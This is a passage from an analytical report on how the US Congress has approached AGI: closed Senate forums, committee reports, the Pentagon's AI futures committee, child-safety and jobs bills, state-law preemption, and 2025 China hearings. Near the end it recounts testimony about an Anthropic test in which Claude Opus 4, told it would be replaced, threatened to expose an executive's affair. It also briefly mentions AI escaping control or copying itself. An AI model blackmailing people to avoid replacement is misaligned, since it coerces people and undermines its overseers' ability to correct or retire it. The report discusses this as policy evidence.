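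The Federation of American Scientists reported broad agreement that uncertainty about AGI was a reason for Congress to plan early, through "no-regrets" steps that would be useful whether AGI came soon or not. Its own options included government testing, war games about loss of control, and a system for companies to report incidents. It also proposed a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies.

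This agreement is limited evidence of what legislators think. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped organise and fund the event, which may have affected who came. The meeting's rules barred participants from revealing who had said what, so the published account does not show whether Foster or Lieu agreed.

A two-year study of AGI would take up little of the available time if AGI is 20 years away, but could take up most of it if AGI is three years away. Congress would be commissioning the study partly to learn when AGI might arrive, so it has to set a deadline before it knows how urgent the problem is.

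### The closed forums of 2023

In 2023, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then the Senate majority leader, argued that traditional committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing this quickly. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead. The topics listed in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", copyright, the workforce and privacy. Schumer ran nine forums that autumn with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. More than 150 experts took part.

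The forums were held in private, which can make it easier for a senator to ask a basic question or for an executive to admit uncertainty. But unlike at a public hearing, outsiders cannot see which senators asked about AGI or how they reacted to the answers. The public record consists mainly of prepared statements and what people told reporters afterwards.

The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) planned to spend an hour on long-term risks and an hour on possible solutions.

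The guests at this session on doomsday had very different concerns, and some usually worked on fraud or jobs. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the Senate about uncontrollable AI that July, and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI. It also lists Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that worked on biological risks. Another guest, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, ran Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices. Axios (2023) also listed Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions.

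In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued against treating doomsday claims as settled and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". She pointed out that technological breakthroughs have often led people to claim that humanity had acquired a power that it could not control and that might destroy it.

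That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that the latest warning is wrong. Anyone who looks back on earlier warnings of extinction will find only false alarms, because a correct one would have left no survivors. Bengio and Russell also based their warnings on specific claims about how developers train AI systems, which senators could examine without deciding whether earlier fears had been foolish.

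Afterwards Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than public warnings about AI had, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

### What the Senate roadmap asked for

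Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, as the Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. In its section on national security, the roadmap acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a definition of AGI or on a threshold for deciding when someone has achieved it. It encourages the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how serious its risks would be, and develop a policy based on the results.

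The senators did not say whether AGI was near or whether it would be good for the United States. A committee that followed their advice could have supported a licensing law, supported a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI, or taken no action.

But they did not assign the work to a particular committee or set a deadline. Several committees could claim AGI, so each could leave the definition to another. The Judiciary Committee had held the main hearings on its dangers, the Commerce Committee would later receive S. 2938, and the Armed Services Committee would receive Rounds's own bill. The roadmap was far more specific about money for innovation. In it, the Senate AI Working Group supported raising federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure proposed by an earlier national security commission.

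Reactions to the roadmap were mostly negative, though IBM's chief executive was among those who praised it. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the responses for Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and lack of detail. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* described "profound uncertainty and lack of consensus" about how to govern AI. That description fit both the Senate's and experts' views on AGI.

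No Senate committee appears to have published the definition or the risk assessment that the four senators asked for. Rounds returned to the subject in July 2025, when he introduced S. 2604, which would give much of the work to the Pentagon.

### A House report with no chapter on AGI

The House task force, chaired by Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published its report on December 17, 2024. The 273-page document has 66 key findings and 15 chapters on subjects such as government use of AI, privacy, national security, intellectual property, energy, health care, agriculture and small business. No chapter is devoted to AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or existential risk.

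The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for rules against catastrophic AI risks, found the word "catastrophic" only once in the report, in a footnote. That count and the list of chapters suggest that extreme risks were a minor concern for the task force, although a word count can miss dangers described in other terms.

The task force preferred to regulate AI in small steps, through the agencies that already oversee each industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, welcomed this. In *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), he praised the task force for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones and rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, also liked the reliance on existing regulators, who know their own industries.

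Existing regulators are well placed to deal with a biased lending model, since they already supervise banks. They are poorly placed to deal with an AI system that copies itself onto other companies' computers, because that problem does not belong to any one industry. Relying on demonstrated harm lets regulators learn from mistakes and correct them, but they could not correct a permanent loss of control.

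Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, made a related criticism. She argued that rules applied after the fact were not enough, and that Congress should require developers to build in safety from the start. Her examples concerned ordinary users, and many other critics also wanted more attention paid to current harms. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, called the lack of privacy protection the technology's real "x-risk", the shorthand for existential risk, because of what it allows companies and governments to do with personal data.

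Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, at first praised the report and was glad it recognised some AI risks as "truly new". He was more critical in an opinion article for The Hill, and his organisation's summary of it called for "decisive action" after two years of deliberation.

The report came out just over two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, so the task force's members had almost no time to turn it into legislation. Covering the report, The Hill noted that lawmakers had introduced more than 100 AI bills in that Congress and that most had failed.

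### The Pentagon's committee on AI futures

Rounds's request for a study had more success because it became section 1535 of the annual defence act. His Senate bill specified "artificial general intelligence", while the act gives the steering committee the broader subject of "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities".

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four senior civilians responsible for procurement, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The secretary of defence can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defence innovation centres. These officials have enough authority to change what the Pentagon buys and how it trains its staff. But the law does not reserve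 a seat for an outside scientist or the Energy Department.

The text in AGORA gives the committee six tasks, several of which prepare the military to use AGI. The committee must write a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also work out what money, staff and infrastructure such systems would need, and how they would affect commanders in the field. Unlike the USCC's proposed programme, the committee would prepare the Pentagon to adopt a system probably built by someone else.

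The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against their use of it. It must propose safeguards that keep people in charge of appropriate decisions "to the extent practical", and study how people could override an AI system. These last two tasks are the closest the section comes to addressing loss of control. The phrase "to the extent practical" could matter in combat, where an officer might argue that waiting for human approval would give the enemy time to strike first.

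Lawfare, a website on law and national security, summarised the committee's work as forecasting, analysing threats, reducing risks and planning for systems such as AGI. That summary leaves out adoption, which appears in two of the six tasks. The section treats AGI as something both to use and to guard against, but the committee's main job is to work out how the Pentagon should adopt advanced AI safely. The law does not direct it to consider whether anyone should build AGI, or what to do if a commercial developer lost control of a model that the military did not use.

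The forecasting task comes closest to what the senators had asked for in 2024. The committee must examine, over several time horizons, technologies that could lead to AGI, including today's frontier models, "world models" (which learn to predict how their surroundings will change) and neuromorphic computing (which uses hardware inspired by the brain). However, the committee does not have to define AGI or estimate its probability, so it could fulfil the task with a survey of technologies that does neither.

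The section does not give the committee the power to demand information from AI companies or test their models. S. 2938 would have given the Energy Department such powers. The Pentagon may get some evidence through neighbouring section 1533, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, sets up a team to develop standards and testing procedures for the AI that the department develops or buys.

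The secretary of defence had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, which must then meet at least once every three months. Its report to the congressional defence committees is due by January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the report, apart from any classified annex.

As of late 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the committee exists or has met. This is only weak evidence that officials missed the deadline, because the law does not require them to announce meetings or publish minutes. If they set up the committee on time, it would have had to meet at least twice by October.

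The Pentagon showed signs of struggling with its existing AI work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that this office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's main AI office, whose head has a seat on the committee, became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump's order. In November, Vincent reported that its website named only two officials and that spokespeople would not say who was running Maven, the military's main AI platform.

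Trump's order could also make the committee's report confusing. The order covers official reports, so the report might have to use "super intelligence" for software the military already owns. It would then need another term for AI that surpasses people.

### Whether study is a way to postpone

The Senate roadmap best fits the complaint that politicians study a problem to avoid dealing with it. The four senators recommended work on AGI, but nobody was responsible for doing it and no decision depended on the result. The House report fits the complaint less well. The House members had mostly concentrated on other subjects, and people can sincerely prefer to base policy on demonstrated harm, though that approach can also be an excuse for delay.

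Section 1535 specifies who leads the committee, sets a deadline and requires a public report, so Congress will be able to see whether the committee did its work. Supporters of stricter rules also wanted the committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which supported both Romney's bill and S. 2938, counted it among five AI policy wins in the defence act. A group trying to delay regulation would be unlikely to have backed those two bills.

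Study could have postponed regulation only if Congress would otherwise have passed a rule, and that is hard to show. Neither Romney's bill nor S. 2938 had passed, but there is no sign that senators held either back until the Pentagon finished its work. A planning committee was easier to approve because it imposed no duties on AI companies and cost little.

Still, the process has been slow, with the committee's report due more than three years after the forum on doomsday scenarios. Section 1535 does not require Congress or the Pentagon to act on the report. S. 2938 would tie study more closely to a decision by requiring its testing programme to end in a plan for permanent oversight.

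In June 2026, before the existing committee's report was due, a draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon to study and prepare for AGI's implications for national security. The initiative would overlap heavily with the existing committee's work, but it could have full-time staff and continue after that committee closes.

If the committee reports on time, legislators can use its findings when they write the defence bill for fiscal year 2028. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027, three months after the end of the period in which Saunders told the Senate AGI could plausibly arrive.

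## AGI as a lower priority: jobs, child safety and state laws

Many members of Congress accept that AI carries risks but want to deal first with harms that people have already suffered, such as fraud, fake sexual images and chatbots that hurt children. These members are neither eager to reach AGI nor especially afraid of it.

### The case for starting with present harms

On May 16, 2023, the day Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Representative Jay Obernolte published *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023). He later co-chaired the House task force on AI, and he has a master's degree in the subject and spent 30 years in software. He wrote that films and sensational news had led people to imagine "evil robots with red laser eyes". He considered the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning".

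He gave examples at a dinner described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said AI could link anonymised personal data back to people, use it to model their behaviour, and then influence their opinions. It could also spread disinformation and make criminals more productive.

Obernolte argued that Congress should agree on which harms it wants to prevent before writing rules against them. Because AI changes so quickly, he preferred passing ten bills a year to one large act like the European Union's. He also wanted rules that would survive a change of majority, since developers would not invest if the next Congress might make their work worthless. This approach favours subjects on which the two parties already agree. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration had already handled more than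 1,000 applications involving AI and medical devices, so existing agencies already had some experience.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, has been blunter. In a statement for a September 2023 hearing, published by the committee as *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and wrote that AI "is not a murderous robot". In remarks at a July 2024 committee meeting, published as *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and said nobody had ever seen such damage from AI. He accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the danger and said this would lead to rules that protected large companies from competition.

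Cruz doesn't want much regulation of present harms either. In the 2023 statement, he doubted that misinformation, discrimination and security problems were "even worthy of new regulation". He makes exceptions for specific abuses that have a specific remedy.

Cruz has also discussed a machine takeover as a risk to weigh against others. GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* describes a 2025 conversation in which Elon Musk put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 10% or 20%. Cruz joked that he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", which the article took to mean that he thought the risk worth taking to beat China. If he accepts odds like Musk's, calling the danger theoretical is not enough to justify inaction.

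Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave a House Oversight subcommittee more evidence of present harms on September 17, 2025. Her testimony (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*) described a local government's tool for screening reports of child neglect. The tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for investigation, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. She also cited swindlers who had cloned voices to pose as older people's relatives and take their savings, and a student loan company in Massachusetts that had agreed to pay $2.5 million over claims that it had failed to guard against its automated lending models harming Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students.

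Turner Lee told the subcommittee that AI companies define AGI differently and that its specific benefits were unclear. She asked members not to "ignore the present uses and challenges" of AI in the race towards AGI. She also expected more autonomous systems to bring greater or unfamiliar risks, and wanted rules to protect people from them.

Her examples are easier to act on than warnings about AGI. An investigator can count the families that a tool flagged, and a court can order a lender to pay. Laws against discrimination already apply, so Congress could help without defining intelligence, by funding the agencies that enforce those laws.

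Her reasons for thinking AGI was distant have not held up as well. She cited a survey of an AI researchers' association in which more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Fake images and chatbots

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz introduced with Amy Klobuchar in 2024, is the clearest success for the kind of bill he prefers. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, as did a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her.

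Cruz called the act "a tailored solution to a real problem". President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. In August 2026 it was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of federal AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe.

Chatbots became the next focus. On September 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). The witnesses were three parents, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Tech Policy Press called it the first major congressional hearing on AI chatbot safety.

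Matthew Raine's son Adam took his own life in April 2025, aged 16. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching him towards suicide". OpenAI has denied in court that it was responsible for Adam's death. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, had died after using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. She testified that chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" him, according to K-12 Dive, a news site on schools. Another mother, who used the name Jane Doe, said her son had begun to harm himself after using the same app.

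Garcia blamed the company's priorities, telling senators, "The goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit," as quoted in CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. A year earlier, Toner had told the Senate how commercial pressure weakened safety rules at OpenAI. Both described companies that released products before making sure they were safe, though Toner was concerned about AGI and Garcia about an app for teenagers.

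At the hearing, Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act, which he and Hawley introduced on September 29. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer over a faulty design. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared this to the right to sue over a defective toy car. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases, with a four-year time limit. The National Law Review noted that people could also sue over harm that predated the law, which companies might challenge as unfair. As of August 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

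In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering minors AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would require companies to verify users' ages and to have each chatbot tell all users that the chatbot is not human and has no professional qualifications. A company could face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or others.

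The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, as parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

Civil liberties and privacy groups found the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Age checks would also require adults to prove that they were not children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology think tank, warned of a "moral panic" and argued that many chatbot bills copy methods that failed on social media, including age verification. Ambrose preferred parental controls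 and safeguards against documented harms. Laws that respond to documented harm can therefore also be too broad, although legislators have more evidence with which to correct them.

### Why victims help a bill

At the GUARD Act's markup, Hawley shared testimonials from families in the room, and the vote was 22 to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Senator Richard Blumenthal thanked the parents and called the issue "a matter of life or death," according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from his office. A senator who voted no would have had to explain the vote to those parents. No family can give similar testimony about AGI, so Bengio and Russell could offer senators only arguments and forecasts, which other experts disputed.

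A narrow remedy also gives opponents less to object to. Hawley called the GUARD Act "common sense, targeted", according to *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senator who wants AI companies to grow quickly can still vote to keep companion chatbots away from 14-year-olds, because the ban affects only some of the companies' products and customers. Even Cruz has introduced a chatbot bill for children, which would require family accounts for younger children and a parent's consent for teenagers.

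But these advantages have helped bills get through committee more than they have helped them become law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill mainly about social media, in July 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. On August 5, 2026, the Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new version, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

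The House had passed its own package on June 29, including the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to an AI. Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the outlook for a federal law as unclear.

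### Jobs today and jobs after AGI

Some members of Congress expect AI to replace particular tasks or occupations, as earlier machines did, and think workers will need help finding other work. Others fear that AI will do most jobs more cheaply than people can. By OpenAI's definition, that is a concern about AGI, even when nobody uses the term.

How Congress should respond to job losses depends on how much of people's work AI can do. If AI replaces bookkeepers, the government can pay for them to train as nurses. But retraining will help far fewer people if AI can do most of the work of nurses and other professionals, and Congress will then have to decide how people without jobs should get an income. Blumenthal called job losses his "biggest nightmare" in 2023, but he could have meant losses in some occupations or in most of them.

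The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would help Congress tell the two apart. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. According to Steptoe's summary, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, sponsors the House version. Neither version had left committee by August 2026.

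The bill would not prevent layoffs, and its figures would depend on how companies explained them. A company that wanted to impress investors might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one worried about bad publicity might hide AI's role. Still, regular figures could show whether job losses were staying within a few occupations, as with earlier automation, or spreading across the economy, which would be an early sign of something close to AGI.

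Obernolte expects AI to make workers richer. He told the Ripon Society that gains in worker productivity had preceded every major expansion of the American economy, which he called "a hard and fast rule". That rule draws on machines that made human labour more valuable, so it is a weaker guide to a machine that could do the whole job, because an employer might gain more by hiring no one.

Turner Lee listed displacement among AI's risks, but her workforce testimony was mostly about training enough skilled people. She wanted better science teaching from primary school onwards, more money for research, and immigration rules that would attract foreign experts. These proposals make sense if people will go on doing most skilled work. A child who started school in 2025 would finish in the late 2030s, and some of the insiders Toner described expected AGI by then.

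*AI in the Everyday* (2025), the official record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on June 4, 2025, includes articles with both outlooks. A 2019 Brookings article argues that some robots become people's co-workers. In a May 2025 Axios article headlined "A white-collar bloodbath", Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. His forecast does not require AGI, since entry-level office work is only part of the economy. But AI able to do that much would probably be on its way to doing senior work too.

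Members were more alarmed at another House subcommittee's discussion of AI. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, said people would soon feel the effects and feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare, according to his office. He seemed to expect much larger disruption than ordinary automation, which has ruined particular towns and trades. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would help cure diseases but feared it would develop faster than Congress could respond.

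A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, links the two concerns. It would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to share AI's gains with workers and require government approval of AI products before release. The second condition resembles the licensing that witnesses concerned about AGI had requested. By contrast, two bills on Steptoe's list of employment bills that passed the House in January 2026 would help small businesses learn to use AI.

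### The fight over state AI laws

While Congress was passing few AI laws, 38 states enacted more than 100 AI measures in 2025, by Turner Lee's count. Companies complained that they would have to follow dozens of different rules. On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years.

Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called the clause "misguided and dangerous" at the June 4 hearing. She argued that states could not wait ten years while AI spread through people's lives, particularly without strong federal rules. The hearing record lists letters and statements from the national associations of state attorneys general and state legislatures, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups.

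In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill that needs only a simple majority cannot include purely regulatory provisions. He presented the ban as necessary to compete with China. "If we lose that race, the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position," he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. His argument was about economic power and did not depend on AGI being possible.

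Marsha Blackburn led the opposition. She argued that the ban violated states' rights and would undermine a new Texas child safety law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also objected, calling the ban a "federal AI power grab". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said it would stop the state from protecting children against AI-made sexual images.

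Blackburn briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She then withdrew her support because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, as Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz's Hands Now* later noted.

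Senators opposed federal limits on state AI laws less strongly than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of a ban gained little by voting for a provision that was about to lose. Within three months Cruz had published a plan that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The vote is better evidence that senators would not block state protections for children and artists without replacing them with federal ones.

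AGI was not a main argument for either side. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closest to raising it. She had voted for the House bill and said afterwards that she had not known about the clause. She defended states' rights and also warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the power to regulate future systems, whether or not one expects AGI.

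The vote still mattered for AGI because a ten-year ban could have stopped states from regulating the most capable models until 2035, well after the earliest dates for AGI that senators had heard. Blackburn and her allies were defending laws that protect children and musicians, but they also preserved states' freedom to deal with catastrophic risks.

### Whether the two causes compete

Critics of AGI warnings argue that talk of future dangers draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some people who fear AGI worry instead that Congress will pass a few popular chatbot bills and consider its work on AI done. Committees do have limited time. The GUARD Act went from introduction to a unanimous committee vote in about six months. S. 2938, the bill to test frontier models, was introduced a month earlier, but in September 2026 its sponsors were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote.

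The gap is partly due to which committees received the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which received the GUARD Act, while S. 2938 went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. In August 2026, the Commerce Committee took up four online child safety bills, some of which dealt with chatbots. Those bills probably did not displace S. 2938, since Cruz opposes broad AI regulation and was unlikely to take it up anyway.

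The sponsors' records also suggest that legislators can work on AGI alongside jobs and child safety. On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with Durbin as S. 2937 and the testing bill with Blumenthal as S. 2938. The GUARD Act and the bill on layoffs followed within six weeks. Blackburn, who had fought the moratorium on behalf of children and musicians, later cosponsored S. 2938.

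Some measures also serve both child safety and AGI safety. At the September 2025 hearing, witnesses asked for safety testing of chatbots, and IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* described growing common ground between child safety campaigners and people working on AI safety. If the government learned to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, it would gain staff and methods that could help it test for deception or resistance to shutdown. At the GUARD Act markup, Blumenthal said, "I'm done with 'trust us'." Senators who have seen a company fail to keep its promise to protect teenagers may also be less willing to trust its promises about superintelligence.

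This overlap has limits. The GUARD Act would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The AI LEAD Act works through lawsuits, so it could not provide a remedy if no one survived to sue, although the prospect of large damages could make developers more careful beforehand. Sponsors may also work harder for bills that voters understand, and Hawley and Blumenthal promoted even S. 2938 without mentioning superintelligence.

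Dealing with present harms first is reasonable if AGI is far away, but like the House task force's reliance on demonstrated harm, it offers no protection against irreversible harm. Someone who doubts that AGI is close could still support testing for such dangers now, as long as the testing did not delay help for people already being hurt.

Obernolte has moved in this direction. By August 2026, he had introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Steptoe's summary, the bill provides for annual audits of large developers, a federal office for AI security, and limits on new state rules about catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

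## Whether the contest with China is about AGI: the hearings of 2025

People on every side of the AI debate in Congress cite China. Cruz gave it as a reason to stop states from regulating AI, the USCC as a reason to build AGI, and Krishnamoorthi as a reason to make AGI safe. They agree that the United States should win a race, but they don't always mean the same one. Some mean a race to build AGI or superintelligence. Others mean competing for the chips and electricity that all advanced AI needs, or using AI more widely than China does and selling it to more of the world.

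A country could win one of these contests and lose another, and each contest calls for different policies. A government that expected AGI soon, and thought the first country to build it would dominate, would keep advanced chips out of China whatever that cost American chipmakers. A government that mainly wanted other countries to depend on American technology might sell China more of them.

### Beall's two races

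The fullest discussion took place on June 25, 2025, at the House Select Committee on the CCP. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who asked Congress for classified tests of advanced AI, told members that the United States was in two races with China. One, he said, was a commercial race, in which the two countries use AI to gain economic, military and diplomatic advantages over each other, as great powers have always done with new tools. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system.

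One country's gain in the commercial race is usually the other's loss, but both could lose the race to superintelligence. Beall still thought it mattered who built it first, because he considered superintelligence especially dangerous in the hands of a hostile country like China. That makes sense if the builder has some chance of controlling the system, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would be equally dangerous whichever country built it.

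For the commercial race, Beall wanted less regulation, faster use of AI by soldiers and intelligence officers, more sales of American systems abroad, and better protection against theft. He cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in 2024. For the race to superintelligence, he wanted the classified tests. He also wanted the United States to open narrow talks with Beijing about limits that each side could verify if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, while the two countries kept competing in everything else.

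But both races involve the same companies, chips and models. A rule change that helps an American company sell a better model this year may also leave less time to prepare for superintelligence. If talks began only when dangerous systems looked imminent, the systems might be finished before the talks were. Beall's tests could give earlier warning about American models, but they could cover only the Chinese models that American officials could obtain.

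Beall offered little evidence about what Chinese leaders want. He recalled watching President Xi Jinping's New Year's speech in 2018 and noticing *The Master Algorithm*, by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, on the bookshelf behind Xi. The book is about the search for a single algorithm that could learn anything. Beall saw its presence as a clear sign that China's leaders took AI very seriously. It is very weak evidence that they were pursuing AGI, but no other witness at the hearing offered anything more direct.

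### Clark's forecast and Mahnken's warning

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI or superintelligence. He told the House Select Committee on the CCP to imagine "a country of geniuses in a data center", and thought companies could build such a system by late 2026 or early 2027. It would meet most definitions of AGI. By December 2026, AI had proved major conjectures but still fell short of human professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

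Clark said that the country had to both win the race and get safety right. He described a test in which Anthropic made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but stressed that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use.

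Clark argued that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. He said DeepSeek's models were as dangerous as American ones and lacked the same safeguards. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in that comparison. He recommended tighter limits on chip exports, government testing of models, and faster use of AI by federal agencies. These recommendations would help in any of the contests with China, so they do not show which one he considered most important.

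Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said the United States could lose by carelessly letting China go on taking its inventions and data, or by letting its own fears slow it down until China overtook it. He called China a "fast follower" that improves on what others invent. The blogger Zvi argued in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that this weakens the case for speed. If China quickly copies each American advance, going faster gives it more to copy, and the United States should look at what helps China follow.

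Mahnken described a long competition over security and technology with no end point. He expected China to use AI to control its population and to help commanders look for the best solution to a military problem. He mainly feared that Chinese leaders would trust the answer too much and start a war over Taiwan that they could not win. That could happen with AI far short of AGI. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world", Mahnken named leaving everything to the market and regulating too much, but said nothing about AGI itself.

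### What members said about AGI

Krishnamoorthi raised AGI at the House Select Committee on the CCP before any witness had spoken. He played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*. It showed the last humans fighting what he called a "rogue AI army", which he described as a form of AGI. He then said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and would use it to watch and suppress Americans.

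These are separate dangers. The army in the film obeys nobody, while the AGI he feared from China would serve the Chinese Communist Party. An American lead might protect people from a Chinese AGI, but not from an American system that escaped control, which Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act was meant to address. He gave no evidence that China was making an all-out push, and the claim conflicts with the accounts by Luong and Chan of a policy aimed at using AI across the economy.

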